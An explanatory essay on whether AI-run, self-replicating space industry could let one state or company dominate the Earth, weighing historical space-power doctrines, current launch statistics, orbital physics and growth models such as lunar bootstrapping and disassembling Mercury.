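# Would a lead in space industry let one state or firm dominate the Earth?

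## What would it mean for a lead in space to be decisive on Earth?

The space industry today consists of rockets, satellites and the ground equipment that works with them. Some researchers who study the long-run effects of artificial intelligence think the industry could grow far larger, and that whoever builds it first could end up dominating everyone else. They assume a world with transformative AI, meaning AI that can do most of the work people do, including research and, through robots, physical work, so that a factory on the Moon could run without anyone living there.

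Suppose one country lands five thousand tonnes of robots, furnaces and solar panels on the Moon. The machines dig up lunar soil, refine it and build more machines, until they can make nearly all their own parts from local materials and energy (a self-replicating industry). If this industry doubles in mass every year, the five thousand tonnes become about five billion after twenty years, more than twice the mass of steel the world now makes in a year. A rival that landed the same equipment three years later has an eighth as much. The leader sells electricity and computing from space to governments that cooperate and threatens the rest with weapons in orbit. Eventually, other governments can no longer refuse its demands.

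These numbers are only illustrations, and how fast such an industry could grow is a separate, hard question. But researchers do defend the basic scenario. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a long paper on what would follow if AI sped up research, argues that one nation or company could grab resources beyond Earth first, turn a temporary technological lead into a huge material one, and come to dominate others "without ever engaging in military actions". It compares this to Russia, which grew from a modest tsardom in the mid-1500s to an empire with fifty times the territory by 1900, partly through better military technology, and which remains powerful largely because of that land. The comparison is weaker support than it seems, because Russia needed about 350 years, it took the land from people it could reach and overpower, and the territory never gave it command over the other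 great powers.

### What "decisive" means

The usual term, decisive strategic advantage, comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), from the research group Forethought, quotes his definition of it as "technological and other advantages sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". This is a very high bar, but it concerns ability, so a state could have such an advantage and never use it. Whether it has one depends as much on what everyone else can do to resist as on what the state owns.

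Many leads in space are not decisive on Earth. The United States launches about 85% of the payload that reaches space, but China still arms, trades and launches as it likes.

Economic dominance comes closer, and people often treat it as the same thing. Forethought's essay asks whether one country could come to produce more than 99% of world output, and treats this as a route to a decisive strategic advantage that needs no aggression and breaks no international norms. The essay deliberately leaves out whether other countries would intervene by force. That omission matters because a poor state can be very hard to coerce. North Korea's economy is about a thousandth the size of America's, but its nuclear weapons still limit what America can do to it. Conversely, a state with an ordinary share of world output would be in a very strong position if it alone had a defence that stopped every incoming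 missile.

A state might be able to dominate the world for five years and then lose that ability as others caught up. Forethought's argument relies on space most heavily to explain how dominance could become permanent. Suppose a country pulls far ahead in technology and reaches 90% of world output. Eventually it reaches the limits of what technology can do, others copy their way to the same limits, and its lead fades. If the country had meanwhile claimed 90% of the solar system's energy and materials, its lead would last, because the others could match its technology and still have only a tenth of the resources. On this account, a country that was already dominant could stay dominant by claiming space resources merely in proportion to its existing size. For space to create the dominance, the leader's share of space resources would have to be larger than its share on Earth. Forethought thinks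 this is plausible but does not try to settle it.

### What the claim needs

To become decisive, a lead in space has to grow, convert into power on Earth, and survive.

If two economies grow at the same steady rate, the ratio between them stays the same. In Forethought's example, if American output is eight times British output and both grow equally fast, it will still be eight times as large in a century. The size of the lead that a head start gives therefore depends on the doubling time, the time a steadily growing industry takes to become twice as large. A three-year head start gives a factor of eight if industry doubles every year, but only about 7% if it doubles every thirty years, as is typical of recent economic history. After that, the ratio widens only if being bigger makes an industry grow faster, or if the leader takes sites and materials that the follower then cannot have. It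 narrows if the follower can copy, since the leader has to invent things that the follower can buy, steal or take apart. Forethought finds copying the most convincing objection to its own case.

The leader also has to convert its lead in space into power on Earth. A billion tonnes of machinery on the Moon does not in itself give its owner power over Berlin or Beijing. Energy from space has to be beamed through the atmosphere to a receiver on some state's territory, with that state's permission. Computing is easier to deliver, because the owner can send the results by radio or laser. Goods from space have to outcompete the same goods made nearby. Weapons in orbit have to do something that missiles, aircraft and submarines don't already do. Above all, they have to counter a rival's second-strike capability, meaning nuclear forces that can survive an attack and retaliate.

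A lead must survive both war and the period before it. Rivals have anti-satellite weapons, which destroy, disable or blind satellites, and missiles that can reach launch pads and control centres on the ground. They can also see a lead developing and act early. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* touches on this in its case for better space law, arguing that other countries would be more likely to intervene "while they were still able to" if exclusive grabs clearly violated international law. A lead is most fragile when it is new, because it then consists of a few landers and a stream of spare parts from Earth, and rivals' forces are at their strongest relative to it. It can therefore be lost years before anyone learns whether it would have grown.

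Any of these conditions can fail while others hold. An industry could grow for decades among the asteroids and sell nothing that anyone on Earth badly needs. A modest fleet of armed satellites might affect the military balance as soon as it was launched, without any growth, and then be destroyed by cheaper missiles. Someone who gave each condition an even chance and treated them as independent would put the whole claim at one in eight, but they are not really independent. Conversion and defence would be much easier with an industry a thousand times the size of Earth's, which raises the joint probability, but rivals would also have a much stronger reason to stop such an industry early, which lowers it.

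### Energy, orbits and gravity

People think the prize in space is so large because the Sun gives off far more energy than the Earth receives or people use. The Sun's output is about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts. The Earth, 150 million kilometres away, intercepts about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts, or roughly half a billionth of the total. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives the fraction as "two-billionths", which is about four times too high, but the error doesn't affect its argument. People use about 2 × 10¹³ watts from all sources, around a hundredth of one percent of the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

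An industry that ran on sunlight in open space would thus have a ceiling some two billion times higher than one that ran on sunlight at the ground. But people still use very little of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. By the same paper's estimate, capturing what falls on less than 2% of the oceans or deserts would be enough to raise world energy consumption a hundredfold. A country and its rivals could therefore all grow enormously without leaving the Earth.

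What a satellite can do to the ground depends on its orbit. A satellite stays up by moving sideways so fast that the Earth curves away beneath it as it falls. In the lower part of low Earth orbit, the region up to about 2,000 km where most satellites are, this takes a speed of nearly 8 km per second, and the satellite circles the planet in about an hour and a half. Meanwhile the Earth turns, so each pass crosses the equator more than 2,000 km west of the one before. A satellite at the usual height of around 500 km is above the horizon of any given town for some ten minutes at most. Satellites in low orbit pass close to the ground but don't stay over one place for long, so an operator who wants one always within reach of a particular place needs a great many, most of which are elsewhere at any moment.

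The higher a satellite orbits, the longer each circuit takes. At about 36,000 km a circuit takes one day, so a satellite above the equator stays over the same point, in what is called geostationary orbit. This suits anything that has to serve one place continuously, such as a television relay or, perhaps one day, a power station. But a beam spreads as it travels, and one sent from geostationary orbit reaches the ground about 65 times as wide as the same beam sent from 550 km.

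The Moon is 384,000 km away, about ten times as far as geostationary orbit, and its soil contains oxygen, silicon, aluminium and iron. Most known asteroids orbit the Sun in the main belt, between Mars and Jupiter, though some come near the Earth. Asteroids contain metals and water, and trips to them take months or years. A radio signal can take more than half an hour to reach the main belt and return, so machines there would have to run themselves. This is one reason plans for industry in deep space rely so heavily on AI.

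The other physical fact that matters is how hard it is to get off the Earth. Escaping the Earth's gravity takes about 63 megajoules per kilogram and escaping the Moon's takes about 2.8, some twenty-two times less. Rockets make the gap matter more, because they have to lift their own fuel. The rocket equation gives the ratio of a rocket's starting mass to its final mass:

m₀ / m₁ = e^(Δv / vₑ)

Here Δv is the total change in speed the rocket must produce and vₑ is the speed of its exhaust, about 3.5 km per second for a good engine of a common type. Reaching low Earth orbit takes a Δv of roughly 9.4 km per second, including losses to air and gravity, so the ratio is about 15 and propellant makes up about 93% of the rocket's mass at launch. Rising from the lunar surface into orbit around the Moon takes about 1.9 km per second, so the ratio is 1.7 and propellant makes up only about 40%. The Moon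 also has no air, so in principle a long electric track could launch cargo from it without a rocket. Coming down to Earth takes little propellant by comparison, because the atmosphere slows anything with a good heat shield.

### Where space activity stands in late 2026

The astronomer Jonathan McDowell's *Satellite statistics*, on Jonathan's Space Pages, lists 3,194 tonnes of payload launched in 2025, a record, though less than half the weight of the iron in the Eiffel Tower. The United States accounted for 2,712 tonnes, or 85%. Its share is the same in his figures for part of 2026, at 1,811 of 2,121 tonnes, while China's is a tenth, at 215 tonnes. Tallies differ somewhat. Aviation Week's *SpaceOps* (2026), citing McDowell's annual analysis, gives 2,921 tons for the United States and 338 for China in 2025, while the consultancy BryceTech, in *Global Orbital Space Launches*, estimates 2,700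 tonnes for the whole world. The ranking is the same in all of them.

Most of the American lead belongs to one company. SpaceX says in its prospectus that it has launched more than 80% of all mass to orbit in every year since 2023 (Fortune, 2026). By June 2026, according to Wall's *Launch monster* (2026), it had launched more satellites than everyone else in history combined. The American lead is smaller in number of launches. Jonathan's Space Pages attributes 181 of the 329 orbital attempts in 2025 to the United States, and Aviation Week attributes 92 to China. China led in payloads for institutional programmes in 2025, with 46% of the mass, according to OECD and European Space Agency figures in the Turkish newspaper Dünya's *Uzay ekonomisinde dengeler değişiyor* (2026). So the American lead in tonnage is largely a lead in one firm's internet satellites.

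In its latest quarterly count, the French tracking company Look Up found 16,819 active satellites, 29% more than a year earlier (Báo Mới, *Gần 17.000 vệ tinh hoạt động quanh Trái Đất*). SpaceX's Starlink network has 11,041 of them, about two-thirds, and China has 1,434. Other counts from 2026 are lower, between about 15,000 and 16,000.

Launch prices are harder to pin down, because SpaceX mostly launches its own satellites and does not publish what that costs. The investor Tunguz, based on his reading of the prospectus, puts the price of launching Falcon 9, the company's main rocket, at $67 million. Falcon 9 can carry about 17 tonnes to low orbit and still land its booster, so a full load costs about $4,000 per kilogram. SpaceX wants its next rocket, Starship, to carry 100 tonnes and be fully reusable. At the same price per launch, that would be $670 per kilogram, but nobody outside the company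 knows what a Starship flight will cost. SpaceX had planned its first attempt to catch both stages at the launch tower for 13 November 2026, according to the investor site article *SpaceX Aktienanalyse* (2026).

Even if launches became much cheaper, most of the industry in the opening scenario would have to be made in space. Solar panels of 20% efficiency would need to cover about 73,000 square kilometres of space near the Earth, a square 270 km on a side, to produce as much power as people now use. At one kilogram per square metre, which is light by today's standards, they would weigh 73 million tonnes. Launching that much at the 2025 rate would take more than twenty thousand years.

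No industry in space yet makes its own equipment. Commercial space revenue came to $544.3 billion in 2025, according to the Space Foundation (2026), but $419.8 billion of that was from satellite navigation and ground stations and equipment, which is mostly business done on Earth. Companies have made small batches of drugs and optical fibre in orbit, using machines launched from the ground. Kulu (2025) cites a US Government Accountability Office finding that standards, costs and slow adoption still hold back manufacturing and assembly in orbit. SpaceX lists manufacturing and energy production on the Moon among its growth plans and in-orbit manufacturing under future markets, according to Via Satellite's *SpaceX's IPO Filing Gives First Look Into Company's Financials* (2026). NASA is planning a Moon Base, and Firefly Aerospace (2026), one of the companies competing for the work, says large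 cargo landers will carry the base's infrastructure from Earth.

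## Were earlier claims that control of space means control of Earth borne out?

Before the United States had a satellite, American politicians and officers were claiming that control of space would bring control of the Earth. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in October 1957, George Reedy argued in a memo to his boss, Lyndon Johnson, then Senate majority leader, that whichever nation conquered outer space would dominate the world of the future, as The Space Review recounts. Johnson opened hearings in November, according to the White House Historical Association. On 7 January 1958 he told Democratic senators that "control of space means control of the world". He said that whoever controlled space could cause droughts and floods, raise the seas and divert the Gulf Stream.

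Nobody has come close to doing any of this, and the speech did not explain how anyone would. Johnson also had political reasons to make it. In the Space Settlement Institute's *George Reedy Interview* (1992), Reedy recalled that the man who sold him on the issue had said it could "clobber the Republicans" and make Johnson president. The Air Force also had an interest, because it wanted the budget for military spaceflight. In *Space Control and National Security*, its chief of staff, White (1958), wrote that the United States "must win and maintain the capability to control space". By contrast, President Eisenhower's foreword to the Science Advisory Committee's *Introduction to Outer Space* that year stressed peaceful use.

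### Bases, Panamas and wells

The U.S. Army made a more concrete plan in its 1959 study, Project Horizon, based on what it called a requirement for "a manned military outpost on the moon". *The Province of All Mankind* (2025), by the historian Stephen Buono, describes a planned base for up to twelve men, with a nuclear reactor and launch stations, on which construction could start as early as 1964. The Army argued that the base would deter attack because an enemy would find it very hard to destroy, so the United States could always retaliate from it. It also argued that if the Soviets got there first, they could stop Americans from landing.

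Scientists attacked this reasoning at once. Lee DuBridge, the president of Caltech, asked why anyone would fire missiles from 240,000 miles away when no likely target was more than 5,000 miles from a missile base on Earth. The science writer Arthur C. Clarke pointed out that missiles from the Moon would take longer to arrive and be easier to detect, and that supplying the base would cost more than it was worth. The long flight would protect the base by giving its crew days of warning, but it would give the enemy the same warning. Simon Ramo, who ran a missile engineering company, remarked that the bottom of the ocean was new too and nobody needed to put the retaliatory force there. The Navy did put a large part of that force under the sea, in submarines that began patrols in 1960. They provided the survivable force the Army wanted from the Moon years before Horizon could have been built.

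Dandridge Cole, an engineer at General Electric, made an argument that depended less on missiles and became known as the Panama theory. He held that space contains a few positions so valuable that the United States had to occupy them before an unfriendly power did, or the Soviets might claim "lunar Panamas" and shut Americans out. The candidates included the Moon and the Lagrange points, five places where the pulls of the Earth and Moon and a spacecraft's own motion balance, so that it keeps its position relative to both. Only two of the five are stable. NATO planners speculated that the West could use nuclear explosions high above the Earth to thicken its natural radiation belts and then control the gaps near the poles, where the belts thin out.

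Cole also popularised the idea that the Earth's gravity is like a well. His admirer G. Harry Stine, a rocket enthusiast and science-fiction author, asked readers to imagine two people throwing rocks at each other, one at the top of a well and one at the bottom. The one at the top can see the rocks coming, has room to dodge and throws with gravity's help.

In 1964 a group from several government agencies sent President Johnson a paper that doubted the doctrine he had helped make famous. The group wrote that space was not necessarily the key to military power, and that a space weapon would be worth having only if it compared well with weapons on Earth in cost, feasibility and effectiveness. The Kennedy and Johnson administrations cancelled most of the Air Force's ambitious projects, and in 1967 the United States joined the Outer Space Treaty, which bans nuclear weapons in orbit and military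 bases on the Moon. Buono gives several reasons besides cost. Many Americans wanted space kept free of war, and the government wanted the world to accept its spy satellites, which was easier if it did not also put weapons in space.

The Soviet Union provided a small test of the claim. For several years it led in rocket power and human spaceflight. This won it prestige and frightened Americans, but it gave the Soviets no control over anyone, and they lost the lead within a decade.

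Daniel Graham, a retired Army general and former head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, revived the idea in 1982 in *High Frontier*. He argued that nations gained enormous strategic advantages by moving early into a new arena, as Britain had on the high seas. He proposed 432 satellites carrying small interceptors to destroy Soviet missiles, along with civilian development of space, including solar power stations. His campaign helped build support for the Strategic Defense Initiative, the missile defence programme that Ronald Reagan announced the following year. The programme never put a working defence into orbit.

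### Dolman's argument

Everett Dolman, a professor at the US Air Force's school for strategists, turned these scattered claims into a theory. In *Astropolitik* (2002) he adapted two older theories of how geography gives states power. Alfred Thayer Mahan, an American naval officer, argued in 1890 that ships can cross the sea in any direction but trade keeps to a few efficient routes. A navy can therefore control the commerce and fleets on those routes by holding a few narrow places, such as Gibraltar, Suez and the Strait of Malacca. Halford Mackinder, a British geographer, expected railways to shift power back to the land by letting one state organise the interior of Eurasia, which he called the heartland. Navies could not reach that state there, and in time it could outbuild them. He thought that whoever ruled eastern Europe would command the heartland and eventually the world.

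Dolman's argument starts from the idea that gravity gives space a terrain. A spacecraft in orbit coasts without using fuel, so the difficulty of a trip depends on the change in speed it requires and hardly at all on distance. Going from low Earth orbit to an orbit around the Moon takes a change of about 4.1 km per second, only 0.3 more than going to geostationary orbit and less than half of what it takes to get from the ground into low orbit. Spacecraft will therefore keep to the paths that require the least change in speed, which Dolman compares to sea lanes. These are usually Hohmann transfers, in which one engine burn takes a craft out of its first orbit and a second settles it into the next.

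Space lanes have chokepoints. The most important is low Earth orbit, because everything that leaves the Earth has to pass through it. Others are the geostationary belt, the stable Lagrange points and, on the ground, the best launch sites. In Mackinder's terms, low Earth orbit corresponds to eastern Europe, and the solar system beyond the Moon to the heartland.

Dolman then assumes that the resources in space are so vast that a state in effective control of them could dictate the political, military and economic fate of every government on Earth. He acknowledges that this is an assumption, and his whole argument depends on it.

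The SAASS Comps Prep Wiki's *Everett Dolman, Astropolitik*, a set of notes for students at his school, lists three measures that follow from his theory: the United States should leave the treaty system, seize military control of low Earth orbit, and create a national agency to coordinate its work in space. Its weapons in orbit would then keep other states from deploying their own. Dolman would let foreign merchant craft through if they declared their missions and flight plans in advance. The United States would police access to space for everybody, much as the British navy once policed the seas.

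Dolman was uneasy about where this could lead. He chose the word Astropolitik to echo Geopolitik, the German school whose ideas the Nazis used, and he wrote that a single state's dominance was neither inevitable nor desirable. But he kept recommending a version of it. In *New Frontiers, Old Realities*, Dolman (2012) predicted that a "coming war with China will be fought for control of outer space". Burris (2013), then an Air Force major, replied that Dolman was drawing lessons from history through theories that already contained the answer, and called the proposal to seize low orbit a "disquieting nostrum".

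The first step is sound, since it is ordinary orbital mechanics, but the step about chokepoints is much weaker. Ships crowd into the Strait of Gibraltar because it is about 14 km wide, with land on both sides. Low Earth orbit surrounds the whole planet, and the region between 200 and 2,000 km up has nearly a thousand times the volume of all the oceans. Everyone must pass through it, but can do so anywhere. The real chokepoints are the launch sites, which are few and lie on the territory of states that can defend them.

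Mackinder's theory was also tested after 1945, when the Soviet Union ruled both the heartland and eastern Europe for more than forty years. The countries around its edge grew richer during that time, and the Soviet Union collapsed. Dolman notes that critics had long accused Mackinder of exaggerating the heartland's potential, but he keeps the analogy.

His better example is GPS, the American satellite navigation system, which he compares to a canal because both are artificial chokepoints that other states come to depend on. That dependence gave the United States some leverage for a while, but Russia had its own system, and China and the European Union then built theirs, partly so that Washington could not switch off something they needed.

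### A hill or a coastline

Soldiers value a hill because they can stay on it, dig in and shoot at people who have to climb towards them. A satellite in low orbit can do none of this. It is above any given town for less than an hour a day in total, its path is predictable enough for amateurs to publish, and it has nothing to hide behind.

Stine's gravity-well analogy also overstates the energy needed to attack a satellite from the ground. Lifting a kilogram to a height of 500 km takes about 4.6 megajoules, while putting it into orbit at that height takes about 34, mostly to give it sideways speed. A missile doesn't need that speed, because it only has to be in the satellite's path at the right moment, and the satellite's own motion does the damage. The analogy holds up better for geostationary orbit and beyond, where a rocket from the ground takes hours to arrive, but a weapon coming down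 from there also takes hours.

In *War in Space* (2020), Bleddyn Bowen, a British scholar of space strategy, argues that command of space does not amount to command of the Earth. He compares Earth orbit to a coastline, where ships can help an army, supply it or cut its supplies, but guns and aircraft on land can reach them. A satellite at 500 km is nearer to the ground below it than London is to Edinburgh. Bowen sees satellites mostly as infrastructure that carries messages, images and timing signals for forces on Earth. Losing them could cripple a campaign, so he expects states to fight over them. He borrows less from Mahan than from naval writers in continental countries, who saw fleets as support for wars decided on land. Dennis (2020) compares the two theorists and asks whether one state will rule from the "ultimate high ground" or whether power in space will spread among many.

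Comparing space to a coastline fits the last sixty years better than comparing it to high ground. But the coastline comparison assumes that everything worth fighting for is on Earth, and Dolman claims this will change.

Dolman credits the earlier work of Daniel Deudney, an American political theorist, with shaping his whole book, but Deudney's *Dark Skies* (2020) criticizes it on different grounds. Deudney argues that space enthusiasts have left out the most important thing people have done in space, which is to build long-range missiles that fly through it. These missiles cut the warning of a nuclear attack from hours to about half an hour, and they left the leading space power as easy to destroy as any other country. He also thinks that images of frontiers, oceans and high ground make it harder to see how fast, crowded and fragile space near the Earth is for anyone fighting there.

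Deudney does not rule out domination from space, and he warns that expansion could make a despotic world government easier to build and maintain. Bowen gives reasons to think that seizing low orbit would not bring control of the Earth. Together they make the strongest case against Dolman's programme, although Deudney fears an outcome that Bowen doubts. Bowen's objection counts for more on the narrower question of whether the old claim was right.

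### The Gulf and Ukraine

Dolman thought the 1991 war against Iraq showed that in future wars involving a major power, "space support will be the decisive factor".

Satellites helped the American-led coalition a great deal in the 1991 Gulf War. GPS was still unfinished, but thousands of receivers let American and allied armour cross the empty desert of southern Iraq and outflank the Iraqi army. Satellites designed to spot Soviet missile launches detected the heat of Iraq's Scud missiles, giving cities and air-defence crews a few minutes' warning. Others carried much of the coalition's communications and supplied its planners with weather data. Iraq had nothing comparable and, once it had lost control of the air, little means of seeing the flanking movement in time.

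But the coalition also had about 540,000 American troops, allied divisions, command of the air and five weeks of bombing before the ground attack. It would probably have won without satellites, though more slowly and with heavier losses. The hunt for Scud missiles shows the limits of satellites most clearly. Satellites detected the launches, but although aircraft flew more than a thousand sorties against the mobile launchers, the survey the Air Force later commissioned could not confirm that the strikes destroyed any of them. Saddam Hussein stayed in power for another twelve years.

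The war in Ukraine is a harder test, because Russia was the older space power. When Russia invaded in February 2022, it had well over a hundred satellites and Ukraine had almost none. About an hour before Russian troops crossed the border, Russian hackers disabled thousands of modems on a commercial satellite network that Ukrainian forces used. Terminals for SpaceX's Starlink network began to arrive within days, and Ukrainian units came to rely on them to direct artillery and send video from drones. The terms of their use depended partly on SpaceX's owner. Western governments also shared intelligence from their satellites, and commercial firms supplied images. Ukraine kept Kyiv, and few observers think it would have fought as well without this help.

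Satellites mattered in the war, though access to them through partners mattered much more than ownership, and they did not decide the outcome. Ukraine had the same help during its 2023 offensive, which stalled in minefields under fire from artillery, helicopters and drones. Russian jammers made GPS-guided shells and rockets miss. Small drones gave both armies a close view of the front without satellite images. The United States, which by then launched most of the world's payload, kept its troops out, in large part because Russia has nuclear weapons.

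Dolman's forecast also failed in Afghanistan, unless "decisive" means only that armies fight better with satellites than without them. The Taliban had no satellites, but they fought the leading space power and its allies for twenty years and retook the country in 2021.

### Would industry in space change the answer?

Official versions of the claim now put more weight on economics. Air Force Space Command's *The Future of Space 2060 & Implications for U.S. Strategy* (2019) opens with Johnson's sentence, though it dates it to January 1959 and calls him Vice President, an office he first held in 1961. The report concludes more mildly that by 2060 space will be "a major engine" of political, economic and military power for the nations that organise best to use it. In the more expansive of its eight possible futures, space contributes at least a tenth of world output. Even in its preferred futures,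 where the United States and its allies lead, most military power in space is held by others. Cole's idea survives in the report's list of military tasks, which calls for American forces able to stop any nation from monopolising the lunar poles or the Lagrange points.

The record since 1957 tests only part of what Johnson, Graham and Dolman believed. Every satellite went up from Earth on a rocket paid for by an economy on Earth. Power in space therefore depended on power on the ground, and nobody could have used it to escape the limits of their position there. Nobody has tried Dolman's programme, since no state has used force to keep others out of orbit. His assumption about resources also remains untested, because no one has yet earned a significant income from anything mined or made beyond the Earth.

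Some of the old objections would be much weaker if machines on the Moon could make satellites from local materials. Clarke's complaint about supply would mostly disappear, and the 1964 group's comparison of costs would have to be redone, because launching from the Moon is much easier than launching from the Earth. Having more satellites also reduces the problem of absence, and Starlink already has enough that its users rarely notice it. Exposure would matter less if an owner could replace satellites faster than rivals could shoot them down. *Resilience from Above* (Garretson, 2026) makes a similar argument about today's forces. Garretson, a retired Air Force officer who co-wrote the 2019 study, warns that a single nuclear explosion in orbit could cripple American and allied satellites, and says the answer is a supply chain off the Earth that can rebuild them from lunar and asteroid material.

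Other lessons do not depend on who builds the satellites or where. Rivals who depended on a service from space built their own once they could afford to, as they did with navigation. A much richer leader might be harder to copy, but its rivals would have more to fear from depending on it. Missiles fired from the Moon would still take days to arrive. Armies without satellites have kept fighting, and governments have refused the demands of stronger space powers, most stubbornly when they had nuclear weapons. Several nuclear powers keep warheads on submarines that nobody is known to be able to track from orbit.

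## How fast could industry in space grow once AI does the work?

Clarke's complaint about supply applies to a lunar base unless the base can supply itself. Most people who have estimated how fast a robotic industry could multiply put its doubling time between a few months and two years. At one doubling a year, a few rocket loads of equipment would grow to the scale of a large country's heavy industry in about two decades. These figures come from spreadsheets and analogies with factories on Earth, because nobody has built even a small part of such an industry in space.

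### Seed, doubling and closure

Engineers call the starting equipment the seed. It mines, refines and builds, and the machines it builds join in the work. If the stock of machines doubles at regular intervals, then

size = seed × 2^(time / doubling time)

A 100-tonne seed that doubles in mass every year grows 1,024-fold in a decade, to about 100,000 tonnes. After another decade, it reaches about 100 million tonnes.

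| Doubling time | After 10 years | After 20 years | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 400 t | 1,600 t | 6,400 t |
| 2 years | 3,200 t | 100,000 t | 3.3 million t |
| 1 year | 100,000 t | 100 million t | 110 billion t |
| 6 months | 100 million t | 110 trillion t | more than the mass of the Moon |

The doubling time matters far more than the size of the seed. Landing twice as much equipment gains one doubling, while halving the doubling time gives twice as many doublings for as long as the growth lasts. The last entry is absurd because the formula has no limits in it, and any real industry would slow down long before then.

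The formula also assumes that the machines can make everything the next machines need. Closure is the share of its parts and materials that an industry can make itself. *Are self replicating machines feasible* puts the required closure at close to 100% for matter, energy and information together. Full closure means making every component and every tool used to make them.

Industry in space could supply most of its own needs by weight and still depend heavily on Earth. The National Space Society reproduces a design for an orbital factory that would turn 143,000 tonnes of lunar aluminium, silicon, glass and other materials into 100,000 tonnes of products. Only 4,900 tonnes of inputs, about 3% of the total, would come from Earth, mostly as parts for microwave tubes and power converters. But at the same ratio, a factory a thousand times larger would need 4.9 million tonnes from Earth, some 1,500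 times what the world launched in 2025.

### Growing a factory on the Moon

In 1980 a NASA summer study examined whether a factory on the Moon could copy itself. Freitas (1981) reported a design that would grow from a 100-ton seed. *1982 Self Replicating Lunar Factory* (1982), the study's own chapter, limits the seed to local resources and established processing methods. The team aimed for one copy a year.

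According to the survey *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, the team chose 100 tons partly because it was about four Apollo lunar landers' worth and NASA could plausibly launch it. They did not calculate the mass from a parts list. The team acknowledged that rigorously proving closure would require listing every part in the factory, down to the screws, and showing that the factory could make each one in the right quantity within a year. Instead, they argued that closure was plausible.

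A plant that first copies itself can finish a large job much sooner, as an example in the survey *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* shows. A 100-ton plant that only made solar cells would need 6,000 years to produce a million tons of them. If the plant and its copies each made one copy a year for ten years, there would be 1,024 plants, and they would finish the job in six more years. Under another proposal in the survey, a seed of less than fifty tons would double in as little as two months, and the first pilot plants would be running by 2000.

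In *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (2016, first published in a journal in 2013), Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues worked out a cheaper way to start. They would land a small set of machines that could not copy itself but could build a cruder set. This second generation would be two and a half times as heavy as the first for the same work, because its builders would have only rough alloys made from lunar soil. Later generations would improve, much as industry on Earth did after 1700, but people on Earth would supply the knowledge and the parts that are hard to make.

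The first set weighs 7.7 tonnes and has five small excavators, two chemical plants, a metal refinery, a machine that makes solar cells, eight 3D printers, three humanoid robots and a power station. Operators on Earth would run the robots at first. The lunar industry would make 90% of its electronics by the third generation and all of them by the sixth, with two years between generations. In the fast version, 41 tonnes landed over the whole period grows into as much as 40,000 tonnes of industry with 100,000 robots. In the slow version, the machines spend half their time on other tasks such as experiments. Only 12 tonnes come from Earth, but the industry stays around 100 tonnes for years and ends at 156.

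Metzger and colleagues suppose that the industry then triples its energy use every year, doubling it about every seven and a half months. It would pass the energy use of the United States eleven years after the fifth generation.

These results depend heavily on how fast the printers work. Eight printers, each making half a kilogram an hour with sunlight 70% of the time, would make about 25 tonnes a year, three times the weight of the whole set. When Metzger and colleagues wrote, commercial printers made 0.10 to 0.15 kilograms an hour. At that speed, eight would make 5 to 7 tonnes a year, less than the set weighs, and Metzger and colleagues calculated that each generation could take ten years. They expected casting and other methods to make up the shortfall. Sunlight matters nearly as much. Cutting it from 70% of the time to 40%, as at a site away from the poles, shrinks the final industry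 more than tenfold.

AI that can do most human work would help a great deal with the labor in this plan. Metzger and colleagues found that if the robots took three times as long to assemble things, the mass launched from Earth doubled to about 83 tonnes, and they left the wages of a growing number of remote operators out of their costs. Capable AI would remove the need for those operators and probably speed up the robots. It would do less about the limits set by sunlight and by how fast a printer can lay down metal, at least until someone designs a better printer and gets it to the Moon.

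They also left out the cost of developing the machines. *Space Development and Space Science Together, an Historic Opportunity* (2016) estimated that developing the industry's hardware and having a permanent human outpost would together cost less than 30% of the combined civil space budgets of the countries behind the International Space Station. The outpost would account for most of that, about 22% of the combined budgets.

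### Taking Mercury apart

The largest project anyone has analysed in this way is a Dyson swarm, a very large number of solar collectors orbiting the Sun. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) calculated how long it would take to build one out of the planet Mercury. They wanted to show that a civilisation not far beyond ours could send probes to other galaxies, and the swarm would supply the energy. They call their method exploratory engineering, which means asking what known physics allows and ignoring whether anyone can build it yet.

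The plan starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. The panels turn a third of the sunlight they receive into useful power, and a tenth of that power is used to launch material off the planet. Half of the material can be made into solar collectors. Making the collectors and putting them in their orbits takes five years, after which they send power back to Mercury to launch more material. On these assumptions, Mercury would be completely dismantled in 31 years and 85 days, with most of its mass leaving in the last four years.

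The five years in this model are the delay before new collectors arrive, though people often read them as a doubling time. Under the model's assumptions, one square kilometre of collector yields about three gigawatts, and a tenth of that power can launch about a million tonnes of material a year. Half of that material makes about 135 square kilometres of new collector, so even with the delay, the swarm doubles roughly every eight months. If it doubled only every five years, a 100-tonne seed would take about 300 years to match the mass of Mercury.

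The weak point of Armstrong and Sandberg's model is that it counts energy and metal but leaves out the mines, furnaces, launchers and factories needed to handle them. The first square kilometre of panels would weigh about 4,000 tonnes, and from the start it is meant to power an operation that digs up and launches a million tonnes a year. Metzger's lunar machines make about three times their own weight in a year. At that rate, making the first year's collectors alone would take well over a hundred thousand tonnes of machinery, which somebody would have to land or build beforehand.

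In an online exchange about space governance, one writer estimated that a full swarm would take more than 20 years but less than 60 to build. The writer called this range a subjective opinion, based partly on an unpublished model that adapts Armstrong and Sandberg's. A reader thought the estimate could be much too slow. A colony that started at a million tonnes would have to grow 10¹⁴-fold to match Mercury's mass. That is about 47 doublings, which would take four years at one a month.

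The arithmetic is right, and the Mercury model gives a similar total of about six years if its five-year delay is cut to six months. But neither side had evidence for the doubling time it preferred, and the reader explicitly left heat out.

Heat is the most serious physical objection to the Mercury plan. The blogger thequantummilkman pointed out in *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* that near the end, the planet would be receiving a sizeable part of the Sun's output. Mercury can lose heat only by radiating it into space, and to radiate all of the Sun's power, its surface would have to reach about 97,000 degrees. No known solid survives much above 4,000. If the machinery must stay below that temperature, heat starts to limit the work after about twenty years, and the rest of the job takes decades longer. If the ground must not melt, it takes centuries.

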